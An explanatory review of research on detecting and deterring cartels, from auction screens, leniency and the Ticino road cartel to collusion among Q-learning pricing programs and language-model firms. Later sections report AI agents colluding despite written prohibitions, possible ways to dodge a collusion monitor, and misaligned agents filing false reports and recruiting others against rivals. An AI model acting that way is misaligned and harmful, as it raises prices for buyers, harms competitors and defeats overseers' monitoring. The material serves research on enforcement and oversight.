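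A defector facing a safe test can bid competitively from then on and expect to pass. The cartel therefore can't threaten it with the fine, only with a price war, which it could already threaten without the screen. So the screen can't support an agreement that would have failed without it. The guarantee covers only firms that compete throughout the monitoring period, so a firm that defects halfway through might still fail. Ortner and colleagues therefore prove their result for long horizons, in which the monitoring period is a small part of the whole.

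One of their safe tests checks for nearly tied bids. Suppose the buyer's maximum price is again 100 and preparing a bid costs 2. For Californian highway work, they cite estimates that preparing a bid costs 2.2% to 3.9% of the engineer's cost estimate. A competitive firm bids only if it expects to recover the 2, so its bid must exceed its cost of doing the work by at least 2. If the best rival bid were often just below its own, the firm could lower its bid by 0.2 and win many more auctions while giving up at most a tenth of its margin. The chance that the best rival bid is within 0.2 below its own therefore can't exceed 0.2/2, or 10%.

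If the authority flags a firm when this happens in more than 25% of 500 auctions, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.4%. Two firms that always bid 100 fail the test. To pass, they must lower the average winning bid to 99.9, which slightly reduces their profits. Firms keep to the agreement because they expect future profits, so this reduction slightly lowers the price they can sustain in the auction before the monitoring period. That in turn lowers the price they can sustain in the auction before it, and so on until, far enough back, the collusive profit disappears.

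This result applies to very few cartels. Without the test, the two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5102 to collude if the buyer cancels any auction with a single bidder. The unravelling argument works in this example only for discount factors between about 0.51020 and 0.51021. Ortner and colleagues claim only that some such range exists. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.9 could take turns winning at 99.8 while the other bids 100. This passes the test and costs them 0.2 per auction.

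Cartels that survive a safe test adapt so that they almost always pass it. The number of firms that fail the test is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

### Missing bids in Japan

Firms that bid 99.8 and 100 leave a gap between the winning bid and the next one, and an authority can test for that too. Suppose a firm wins 100 auctions at a price of 1,000 each. If it could have raised every bid by 1% and still won them all, it gave up 1,000 in revenue. A competitive firm wouldn't do that, so it should lose at least about one win in 100 if it raises its bids by 1%. The authority doesn't need to know the firm's costs. If they are higher, each win is less profitable, so the firm would have to lose even more wins before a rise became unprofitable.

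*Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019) reports such gaps in about 78,000 construction auctions held by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation between 2001 and 2006. The auctions had a median of ten bidders, yet very few losing bids were close to the winning bid. There was no similar gap between the second-lowest and third-lowest bids. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) shows that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders know about each other.

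Japan's competition authority implicated four bidding rings in these auctions, one each for traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and pre-stressed concrete. After it began investigating, the gap disappeared in every case except concrete, where the firms at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since rounded bids would have left one after the investigations too. Renegotiation doesn't explain it either, because the gap also appears in contracts whose price didn't rise later.

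It is less clear that cartels created the gap to avoid detection. Ortner and colleagues argue that they may have, because authorities often flag auctions with unusually close bids. In about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, they find few close bids and few winning bids near the maximum price, as their explanation predicts. But they call this evidence suggestive and mention another explanation, in which a mediator coordinates the bids. A cartel might also leave a gap so that the wrong firm doesn't win by mistake.

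If a cartel fills the gap with close losing bids, another test may detect it. Under competition, two firms with almost equal bids should each win about half the time, so narrow winners and narrow losers should look alike. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to auctions for school milk in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut whoever had supplied a district the year before. In the colluding auctions, narrow winners were much more likely than narrow losers to be the previous supplier. The other auctions showed no significant difference, even though the sample was more than ten times as large.

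*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes similar evidence from Japanese auctions in which firms bid again if no bid met a secret maximum price. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first-round bids were almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time.

An authority can combine such tests, because it is also safe to investigate firms that fail any one of several safe tests. To pass them all, a cartel has to include some close bids and let either firm win those auctions, which makes it harder for the cartel to decide who gets each contract.

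### A cartel that looked competitive

A cartel that is well-organised enough can pass demanding tests without losing much profit. From January 1999 to March 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged nearly every contract. Imhof and colleagues reconstruct the scheme from the cartel's 13-article written agreement.

Seventeen firms held weekly meetings at which they had to announce every public tender and every private contract above 20,000 francs. They assigned each job based partly on how much work a firm already had and how close it was to the site. Each firm worked out a bid beforehand, and any firm whose bid was below the chosen winner's had to raise it. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt. Twelve of the road builders jointly controlled 60% to 80% of the local supply, and a new entrant couldn't bring in hot asphalt from far away because it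 would cool on the way.

Because the jobs tended to go to firms with low costs, the bids rose and fell with costs as they would under competition. Imhof and colleagues applied two standard tests from Bajari and Ye (2003) to pairs of firms. One checks whether two firms' bids still move together after allowing for costs such as distance and workload. The other checks whether the firms respond to those costs in the same way.

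| Result | Pairs during the cartel | Pairs after the cartel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed both tests | 4 of 103 | 2 of 26 |
| Failed one test | 56 of 103 | 11 of 26 |
| Failed neither test | 43 of 103 | 13 of 26 |

An authority that investigated only pairs failing both tests would have flagged 4% of pairs during the cartel and 8% afterwards. If it had investigated every pair that failed at least one test, it would have flagged 58% during the cartel and half afterwards. The later sample is small, but these tests did little to separate collusion from competition.

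The second test isn't safe either. Ortner and colleagues point out that two cartel members could respond to costs in opposite ways, so that a third firm couldn't match both however it bid. The cartel could then use the test to punish a defector.

Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%. The canton's engineers didn't notice, because their cost estimates had come to reflect the cartel's prices. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were roughly 30 percentage points below those estimates.

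Imhof and colleagues write that the cartel deliberately mimicked competition. It required losing bids to be justifiable from the tender documents, but its agreement took effect four years before Bajari and Ye published their tests, so the firms can't have designed it to pass them. Giving each job to a firm with low costs also makes a cartel more profitable. The Ticino case is therefore better evidence that a fixed screen can miss a profitable cartel than that the cartel learned to beat the screen. Imhof and colleagues think simpler screens based on the distribution of bids would probably have found anomalies, and they recommend using several kinds of screen together.

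### Making cheating harder to see

Firms in Ticino could see who had bid what in every tender, so they could identify a defector. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled the opposite case, in which firms observe only a market price that also depends on random demand. When the price is low, firms can't tell whether somebody cheated or customers bought less.

In the example with a profit of 100, suppose each firm sees a bad signal in 10% of periods when both cooperate and in 60% when one of them cheats. If they compete forever after the first bad signal, the agreement needs a discount factor of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. If their discount factor is 0.9, a price war of four periods is enough to deter cheating, but each firm's expected profits are then worth about 382 instead of 500. Both firms know that nobody cheated, but they still have to fight the price war because cheating would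 otherwise go unpunished.

More frequent decisions usually help a cartel, since the next period's profits arrive sooner. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed in 2007 that noise can reverse this. In their model of two firms selling the same product, collusion becomes impossible as the firms adjust their output more and more often. Each short period contains so little information that the firms can't punish cheating without also starting too many price wars by mistake.

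An authority can add noise on purpose. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, study auctions in which Japan's ministry began to choose winners partly on subjective scores. The cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. Chassang and Kawai argue that scoring should raise prices in a competitive market, because price counts for less. In these auctions, scoring lowered prices, which suggests that many bidders had been colluding and that the noise weakened their agreements.

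A minimum price can also weaken a cartel, by making price wars less costly for the firms. Suppose the two firms can't charge less than 40, and each earns 20 per period during a price war. The agreement then holds only if the discount factor is at least 50/(100 - 20), or 0.625, the same threshold as with an expected fine of 20. The authority doesn't have to detect anything, so hiding evidence doesn't help the firms.

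A minimum price may make buyers in competitive auctions pay too much. Chassang and Kawai recommend setting it near the low end of past winning bids, to limit price wars without directly raising prices. When Japanese municipalities introduced minimum prices, bids fell and more firms entered in auctions that had probably been rigged.

### Rewarding the first firm to confess

Leniency programmes spare the first cartel member that confesses. Chassang and Kawai call the American programme the leading source of legally usable information on cartels. If a firm can undercut the cartel and confess at the same time, it keeps the extra profit and escapes the fine. With an expected fine of 20, this option raises the threshold for collusion from 0.625 to 0.70.

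Leniency also changes what happens once an investigation begins. Suppose conviction costs each of two firms 200. If both stay silent, each pays on average 200 times the chance of conviction. If the first to confess goes free, both rush to confess, and each has an even chance of being first.

| Chance of conviction without a confession | Expected fine if both stay silent | Expected fine if both rush to confess |
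| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 160 | 100 |

Leniency raises the expected fine when the authority has weak evidence and lowers it when the evidence is strong. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo analysed this tension in 2003. Reduced fines can encourage firms to collude in the first place, but they may still be worthwhile for an authority with limited resources.

Cartel members can also use leniency to punish defectors. Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.4, and each threatens to confess in the next period if the other undercuts it. Undercutting then earns 100, minus an expected fine of 20 and a later fine with a present value of 80, for a total of zero. Keeping to the agreement is worth (50 - 20)/0.6 = 50, so the firms can sustain collusion that would fail without the threat. The threat doesn't work if the defector confesses first, so the authority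 should let firms apply for leniency quickly and without a complete file of evidence.

Nathan Miller's 2009 study found that after the United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, the number of cartels discovered rose and then fell below its earlier level. This is encouraging, because it is what we would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The later fall alone would be weak evidence of deterrence, because better concealment would also reduce discoveries.

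Recent figures on leniency applications are ambiguous in the same way. Surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded a steep fall in applications in the second half of the 2010s. There may have been fewer cartels to report, firms may have feared that customers would sue them after they confessed, or cartels may have learned to leave their members with less evidence to hand over. Leniency also can't reach firms that keep prices high without an agreement, since they have nothing to confess.

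### Telling deterrence from concealment

The most direct evidence that cartels adapt to screens comes from an experiment in which Kawai and Nakabayashi disclosed information to one group of firms and compared their bidding with a control group's. Afterwards, the treated firms' bids passed a test for bid rigging, but Kawai and Nakabayashi find evidence that the firms were still colluding and had started to conceal it. An authority that looked only at the test would have concluded that the collusion had stopped.

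To find out whether a fixed rule removes collusion, an authority has to measure prices as well as test results. It could randomly assign regions to a higher fine, a published safe test, a minimum price or no change, and keep each rule unchanged for several years. It would compare winning bids with the cost of labour and materials, because estimates based on past bids can reflect the cartel's prices, as they did in Ticino.

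If prices fell towards costs and stayed there, the rule would have removed most of the collusion. If bids began to pass the test while prices stayed high, the rule would have changed only how the cartels bid. Higher prices than in the regions without a new rule would suggest that the cartels had found a way to use the rule against defectors. If prices fell at first but slowly rose again over the years, with costs and the rule unchanged, firms would probably have learned to collude despite the rule.

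## What sustains and what breaks collusion among learning algorithms

Members of a cartel keep prices high because they know that undercutting the others would start a price war. Pricing programs can also keep prices high, even without exchanging messages, but researchers disagree about whether a similar threat is responsible. If so, an authority could break up the collusion by making retaliation impossible or expensive. Otherwise, it needs another way to bring prices down.

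### Q-learning and the price war

A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action. After it takes an action, it updates that action's estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (payoff + *γ* × best current estimate - old estimate).

Here *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose a seller's highest estimate for any price is 100, and charging that price earns 10. With *α* = 0.15 and *γ* = 0.95, the estimate rises by 0.15 × (10 + 95 - 100) = 0.75. The estimates for the other prices don't change. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing a price at random.

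*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two Q-learning programs competed in a simulated market, each choosing from 15 prices. Each program stored both prices from the previous period, so it kept one estimate per price for each of 225 situations. Both explored less over time. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive price of about 1.47, in a market where a joint monopoly would charge about 1.92.

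Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its price too, and over the next few periods both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. The undercutting was usually unprofitable. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned a "reward-punishment scheme", much like the price wars that hold a cartel together. This interpretation is a large part of why competition authorities took an interest, since sellers who keep prices high by retaliating look like a cartel.

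### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe programs that cooperate even though they can't punish anyone. Two players, Alice and Bob, each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. With *g* = 1.8, Alice's payoffs are as follows.

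| | Bob invests | Bob keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice invests | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Alice keeps | 3.8 | 2.0 |

A player earns 0.2 more by keeping the money than by investing it, whatever the other player does. But two Q-learning programs with no memory of past rounds invest most of the time.

The reason is that each program in effect compares investing when the other invests with keeping when the other keeps, so it misses the extra 0.2 a round it could earn by keeping while the other invests. While both invest, each learns that investing is worth 3.6 a round. An occasional experiment with keeping earns 3.8, so the estimate for keeping rises until one program switches. The other program's investments then earn only 1.8, so it soon switches too. With both keeping, each earns 2 a round, and the estimate for keeping falls quickly because both programs update it almost every round. The estimate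 for investing hardly changes because they rarely invest. Both programs therefore go back to investing.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and work out when it can last. If both programs start with the same estimates, cooperation is possible only when the share of rounds in which they choose at random is below 1 - √((2 - *g*)/*g*). This limit is 67% for *g* = 1.8 and about 10% for *g* = 1.1. Below the limit, the outcome still depends on the starting estimates. When programs that choose at random in 10% of rounds do cooperate at *g* = 1.8, the formula implies that they prefer investing about 99% of the time.

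A no-regret learner wouldn't make this mistake for long. If it invested for 1,000 rounds, it would earn 200 less than it would have by keeping, given the same moves by the other player. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cooperation disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. A market designer can help by telling each program enough about what its other actions would have earned.

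This gives an enforcer an unusual fixed rule that works by helping the agents learn. It needs no inspections or fines, but an authority that looked only for retaliation would never see the need for it. The rule has a drawback where sellers do rely on threats, because information about what other prices would have earned can reveal what rivals charged, making it easier for a cartel to spot a defector.

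### An audit of the learned threat

The programs in Calvano's experiment had a memory, so they could have learned to punish. To find out whether they had, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market for two million periods each. They then switched off learning and exploration, so each program acted only on what it had already learned. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

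The price war was easy to reproduce. After a forced undercut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the undercutting lost money in 92% of them. The other tests were much less consistent with a learned threat.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Force one program to raise its price for a period | The rival cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Match a program with an opponent that charges a high price until undercut, then competes for ever | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
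| Match programs from different training runs | The price index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 |
| Calculate the best way to depart from the usual prices | Profit rises by 17.5% on average |

The last result is the strongest evidence against deterrence. Calvano's test makes a program undercut once and then return to its usual policy, so the program takes part in the price war that follows. A seller that could plan ahead would choose its next prices to exploit the rival's reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each program's actual policy and found that in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could gain by switching to that plan.

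These high prices last because neither program tries the profitable departure, so they aren't stable collusion. As exploration fades, the programs keep encountering the same few situations, and their estimates for everything else stay close to the starting values or reflect a handful of old trials.

The 17.5% figure assumes that the departing seller knows its rival's whole policy and that the rival never learns from what happens. Real sellers couldn't count on either. The gain also depends on training, and averaged 10.4% in five pairs trained with Calvano's own stopping rule.

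Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give more weight to another finding, that prices in 914 pairs return to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. Prices in these pairs would therefore recover after any disturbance, whether or not it was an undercut. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a real punishment scheme in which firms always resume the agreed price would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge a similar objection to the evidence from the response to a price rise, which is that a threat can cover any departure from the agreed price, including an upward one.

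To check whether the programs were too simple to carry out punishment, they also wrote two punishing policies by hand. Both fit in a table the same size as the programs' own. The programs' tables could therefore have held a punishing policy, but training didn't produce one that worked against a seller able to plan.

#### New partners

Prices fell when programs that had not trained together were paired, which suggests that each had adapted to one particular rival. Calvano and colleagues had already paired programs with new partners and let them keep learning. The extra profit from collusion fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

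An authority could use this by regularly changing which sellers compete, for instance by rotating them among regional markets. Whether that is practical depends on how often prices change. If programs need 30,000 periods to coordinate again, that takes 82 years if prices are set once a day, but only three weeks if they are set once a minute.

The rotation could follow a fixed schedule, but sellers might adapt to it. In earlier work that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso build on, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion survives a switch to a new rival when each program can see only its own last price. A program with so little information can't adapt as closely to a particular rival. A seller that expects rotation might therefore do better with simpler software.

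Accidental coordination may also be less common in real markets than in this one, where each seller can choose from only 15 prices. With 200 prices and the same amount of training, the average index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, though more training might raise it again.

#### What this means for fines and leniency

Leniency programmes and rewards for informers are unlikely to help against algorithms that never try a betrayal that is already profitable. A fine that depends on the price is more promising, because an algorithm learns about it by charging high prices. But the fine has to be in place while the algorithm is still exploring. If it is introduced later, the algorithm may learn that its usual price has become less profitable without having good estimates of what other prices would earn.

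Better software could make the problem smaller or larger. A program that plans well would find the profitable departure and take it, which would end this kind of coordination. But it might also find that a credible threat would keep both sellers' prices high, which the Q-learning programs mostly failed to learn.

### Taking retaliation out of the software

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, start from Calvano's reading and try to remove the threat of retaliation during training. They use the economist Dilip Abreu's theory of simple penal codes. A simple penal code sets out an agreed course of play and a punishment for each player who departs from it, chosen so that no player gains by departing, even during a punishment.

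They define punishment statistically, by comparing the prices a seller charges after its rival has cooperated with the prices it charges after the rival has defected. Suppose a seller charges a high price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after a defection, and a low price otherwise. The total variation distance between the two patterns is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. A seller that ignores what its rival did has a distance of 0.

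The method, called CURB, changes training in two ways:

- It subtracts a penalty from the seller's profit, equal to this distance times a chosen weight. With a weight of 0.5, the seller in the example loses 0.35 of its monopoly profit every period.
- Every 100 periods, it adds five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts a cooperating rival and the rival doesn't retaliate.

Two sellers could avoid the penalty by each always charging the monopoly price, whatever the other did. The invented experiences make undercutting look attractive so that the sellers don't settle into that pattern.

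In a market with Calvano's demand and prices, the collusion index was 0.88 without the method, 0.003 with a weight of 0.2, and 0.002 with a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.05 had almost no effect. (This index uses profits instead of prices, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.67 in the audit.) The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone left it close to its original level. With three sellers, a weight of 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 still brought the index near zero. The method also worked when the sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion when neural networks replaced the tables of estimates.

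Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a proof that, for two sellers, a large enough penalty rules out every collusive outcome that depends on punishment. The proof doesn't explain the experimental results, because it requires a penalty weight at least about twice the largest they tried. Profits in this market vary by almost exactly one monopoly profit, so the required weight is at least about 1.

The argument also seems to have a gap. The penalty depends on the seller's whole policy, so in any period it is the same whichever price the seller charges. Q-learning compares one price with another, and a penalty that is the same for every price doesn't change the comparison. The proof assumes that the seller compares whole policies and would therefore find that giving up retaliation removes the penalty. In the experiments, the penalty is estimated from the last 500 periods and changes with the seller's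 behaviour, which may be why it still has an effect.

The method's success in lowering the index in the experiment doesn't show what caused the collusion. The method might work by removing a real threat. But it also discourages any response to a rival's price, including the habits that bring a trained pair back to its usual prices, and it gives the programs artificial experience of undercutting, which the programs in the audit lacked. These other effects could also explain the fall.

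#### Who would install it

A seller has no reason to install software that removes almost all of its collusive profit, so an authority would have to require it and check that sellers complied. This would be a fixed rule, and in the experiments it held for three million training periods, much longer than any field trial of enforcement. But the sellers could only choose a price from a short list and remember one period, which left them few ways to get around the rule.

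A program with a longer memory might escape much of the penalty by waiting two periods before retaliating, because the penalty depends on how a seller responds to its rival's previous price. Delayed retaliation would be an action missing from the rule. An authority could measure responses over longer periods, at the risk of penalising more innocent behaviour.

The penalty already risks punishing innocent behaviour, because a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does, to avoid losing customers. Costs, demand and the competitive price stayed constant in the experiments, but in a real market the penalty could discourage sellers from competing. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the designer can choose what counts as a defection, but choosing well requires knowing a lot about the market.

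### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can try to prevent collusion without access to the sellers' software, because it controls which offers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two rules for choosing which offers to show prominently. One uses sellers' current prices. The other also uses past prices, so that a seller that cuts its price can keep an advantage afterwards.

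The cartel example with a total profit of 100 shows why history can matter. Without the platform's help, a firm profits from undercutting for only one period. Suppose the platform shows only that firm's offer for *n* periods in total, as long as the firm doesn't raise its price, so the other firm can't retaliate until then. Undercutting is now worth 100(1 - *δ*ⁿ)/(1 - *δ*), compared with 50/(1 - *δ*) for keeping to the agreement, so the agreement holds only if *δ*ⁿ is at least 0.5.

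| Periods of protection | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (the undercutting itself) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The more patient the firms are, the longer the protection must last to make one of them break the agreement. A firm that sets its price once a month and values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would keep to the agreement unless the protection lasted 79 months. The calculation also assumes that the firms share the market equally at one price, but they might do better by taking turns as the protected seller.

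Johnson and colleagues' two rules are both fixed, so the comparison shows what memory can add to a fixed rule, but not whether anyone should revise the rule.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero and colleagues (2022) let the platform learn its rule. Acting as a leader, the platform tries a rule on simulated sellers that learn to respond to it, then uses the results to improve the rule. Because it learns in simulation, the platform can then commit to the rule it has found, and real sellers can't manipulate what it learns in the way the patient site manipulated what the town learned. But how well the rule works depends on how closely the simulated sellers match real ones, which might have options that the simulation left out.

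Sivachandran and Paleja compared their method with both rules from Johnson and colleagues. They trained sellers under each rule and then tested them in the ordinary market, without the rule.

| Training | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Collusion index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.882 |
| Prominence based on current prices | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.071 |
| Prominence that also depends on past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.043 |
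| CURB, weight 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

The figures show what behavior remains after the platform drops its rule, so they aren't a fair test of how well either rule works while in force. They suggest that a rule can have a lasting effect on programs that have stopped learning, though programs that kept learning could start to collude again.

### Language models in a market with fines

Language models start with more knowledge than algorithms that rely on a table of estimates. They can read a rule and reason about how to respond before they are ever fined. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written prohibition alone stops them from colluding.

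Two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much to produce of two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The models could see past prices, quantities and profits and write notes for later rounds, but they couldn't send each other messages. The natural way to collude was for each firm to leave one good to the other.

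With the demand figures from the study this experiment replicates, each competing firm would make about 47 units of the good that is cheaper for it to produce and 27 of the other, and earn 1,444 a round. If each firm made only its cheaper good, it would make 60 units and earn 1,800 a round, and the price would rise from about 63 to 70.

Each of the three regimes had 90 runs. In the first, only the market restricted the firms. In the second, each model's instructions prohibited collusion and warned that its decisions might be monitored. In the third, a separate program monitored the market for signs that firms were dividing it and applied a published scale of sanctions. The program first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm for five rounds. Firms could recover their standing by competing again.

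| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity, from 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No governance | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Published sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Sanctions reduced the average severity for all six combinations of models. The prohibition, which had an expected sanction of zero, gave no reliable improvement, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60. With the figures above, each firm earns an extra 356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the expected fine cancels that gain if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. At the top rate, a 20% chance is enough.

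Part of the sanctions' effect came from actually imposing them. Firms were sanctioned in 81 of the 90 runs and received 427 fines in all, nearly five a run. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so the firms usually divided the market, or came close enough to trigger the monitor, before they changed their behaviour.

#### A published rule that stayed fixed

A public document set out the sanctions, including the scale of fines, and nobody could alter it during a run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had tried several versions in earlier tests and chose one before collecting the main results. The successful regime was therefore a fixed rule. The experiment compares sanctions with no sanctions, so it can't show whether changing the rule would have worked better or worse.

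The way they measured collusion may also make the sanctions look more effective than they were. The severity scale depends on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, and the monitor checked the same two things. Firms could have learned to collude in a way that neither the scale nor the monitor would detect.

For example, both firms could cut production while keeping the competitive proportions, each making about 38 units of its cheaper good and 22 of the other. The price would again be 70, and each firm would earn about 1,582 a round, or 137 more than by competing. The severity score would be zero. The monitor also checked for sudden joint changes in output, but firms could avoid those by cutting gradually. It is unclear whether any firms did this. Average total profit fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 under the sanctions, but fines account for some of the drop.

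### When agents turn the enforcement against each other

The monitor in that market was a program that the firms couldn't influence. Many online platforms instead rely on users to report violations, which gives users a way to harm their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, ICML 2026) studies this in three simulated settings: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. The study is about broken norms and false reports, not collusion, but it compares several enforcement rules against the same agents.

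Half the agents in each simulation were well behaved. The others were models either trained on harmful material unrelated to the simulation, such as bad medical advice, or instructed to win at all costs. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent from the market.

The badly behaved agents used that rule to get rid of competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the models trained on harmful material filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, the same models reported mostly real violations. A firm that overfishes harms everyone on the lake, so reporting it was in their interest.

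Checking each report with a small language model helped, but reporters still faced no penalty for false reports. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred false reports, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistake. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried giving each reporter a reliability score. If *v* of an agent's reports have passed the check and *f* have failed, its score is (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), so a new agent starts at two thirds. When an agent is reported, the platform adds up the reporters' scores and checks the reported agent only if the total reaches two thirds.

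An agent can protect this score by mixing false reports with true ones. To prevent that, their preferred rule makes each false report count more than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as three failures, the second as six and the third as nine. The table shows what happens to an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| Reports of each kind | Equal weights | Each false report counts three times | Escalating weights |
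| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

After filing five reports of each kind, the agent can still trigger a check with two more if the weights are equal, but it needs six more if the weights escalate.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules in 12 combinations of setting and agent type, running each eight times. They scored each rule by how often it removes agents that break norms relative to how often it removes agents that don't. A rule that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random.

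| Rule | Worst score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating weights | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Escalating weights came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never did badly, although other rules sometimes did much better. An enforcer that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face therefore has good reason to prefer escalating weights.

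All five rules were fixed, including the formulas for the reliability scores, so the study is evidence for fixed rules that depend on an agent's record. It gives less evidence about how those rules would fare against agents with time to study them, because each simulation lasted 15 rounds and the agents could see only the last five. An agent with more experience might work out how many false reports it could make and still come out ahead, or return under a new name with a fresh score. Several agents might also agree to report the same competitor, and a few of the badly behaved models tried to recruit others to do this.

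### An experiment with both long training and enforcement

Most of this research studies either long training without enforcement or enforcement with very little learning. The Q-learning programs in the audit had two million periods of practice, but no authority fined them. The language models faced sanctions for 15 rounds in one study and a few dozen in the other. Nobody updated the models themselves, so they adapted only by reading their recent history and notes. CURB is the main exception, but its sellers had few actions to discover.

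To test whether learning agents eventually exploit a fixed rule, researchers would have to train the same capable agents for a long time under different rules. They could start with the two-good market and let the firms send messages, divide the market or cut production together. After each batch of rounds, they would update the language models to earn more profit after fines. Every regime with enforcement would have the same average number of inspections and maximum fine. At the start, the expected fine would have to exceed the gain from every known form of collusion.

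| Regime | Timing of inspections | Monitoring methods | Likely meaning if prices fell at first and rose later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement | None | None | The agents learned to collude without any rule to exploit |
| Fixed and predictable | Every tenth round | Never change | They learned the timetable or how to hide |
| Fixed and random | One round in ten on average | Never change | They learned how to hide |
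| Revised | One round in ten on average | Updated at regular intervals | They learned faster than the enforcer, or learned how it makes its revisions |

In a simulation the researchers know every firm's costs, so they could compare prices with the competitive level instead of relying on the monitor. They would also have to keep training the algorithms well after prices had settled, because a rule that holds for the first million rounds might fail later.

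They could then stop the training and repeat the tests from the audit. Pairing agents with a new rival would show whether their collusion depended on a particular one. Training a new agent to exploit each firm's policy would show whether a threat protected the agreement. Moving agents from the fixed regime to the revised one would show whether they had learned to evade one set of monitoring methods or had become better at evasion in general.

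If 5.6% of runs ended in severe collusion under one rule and 20% under another, about 83 independent runs under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Runs that start from the same language model aren't fully independent, so the researchers would also need several different models.
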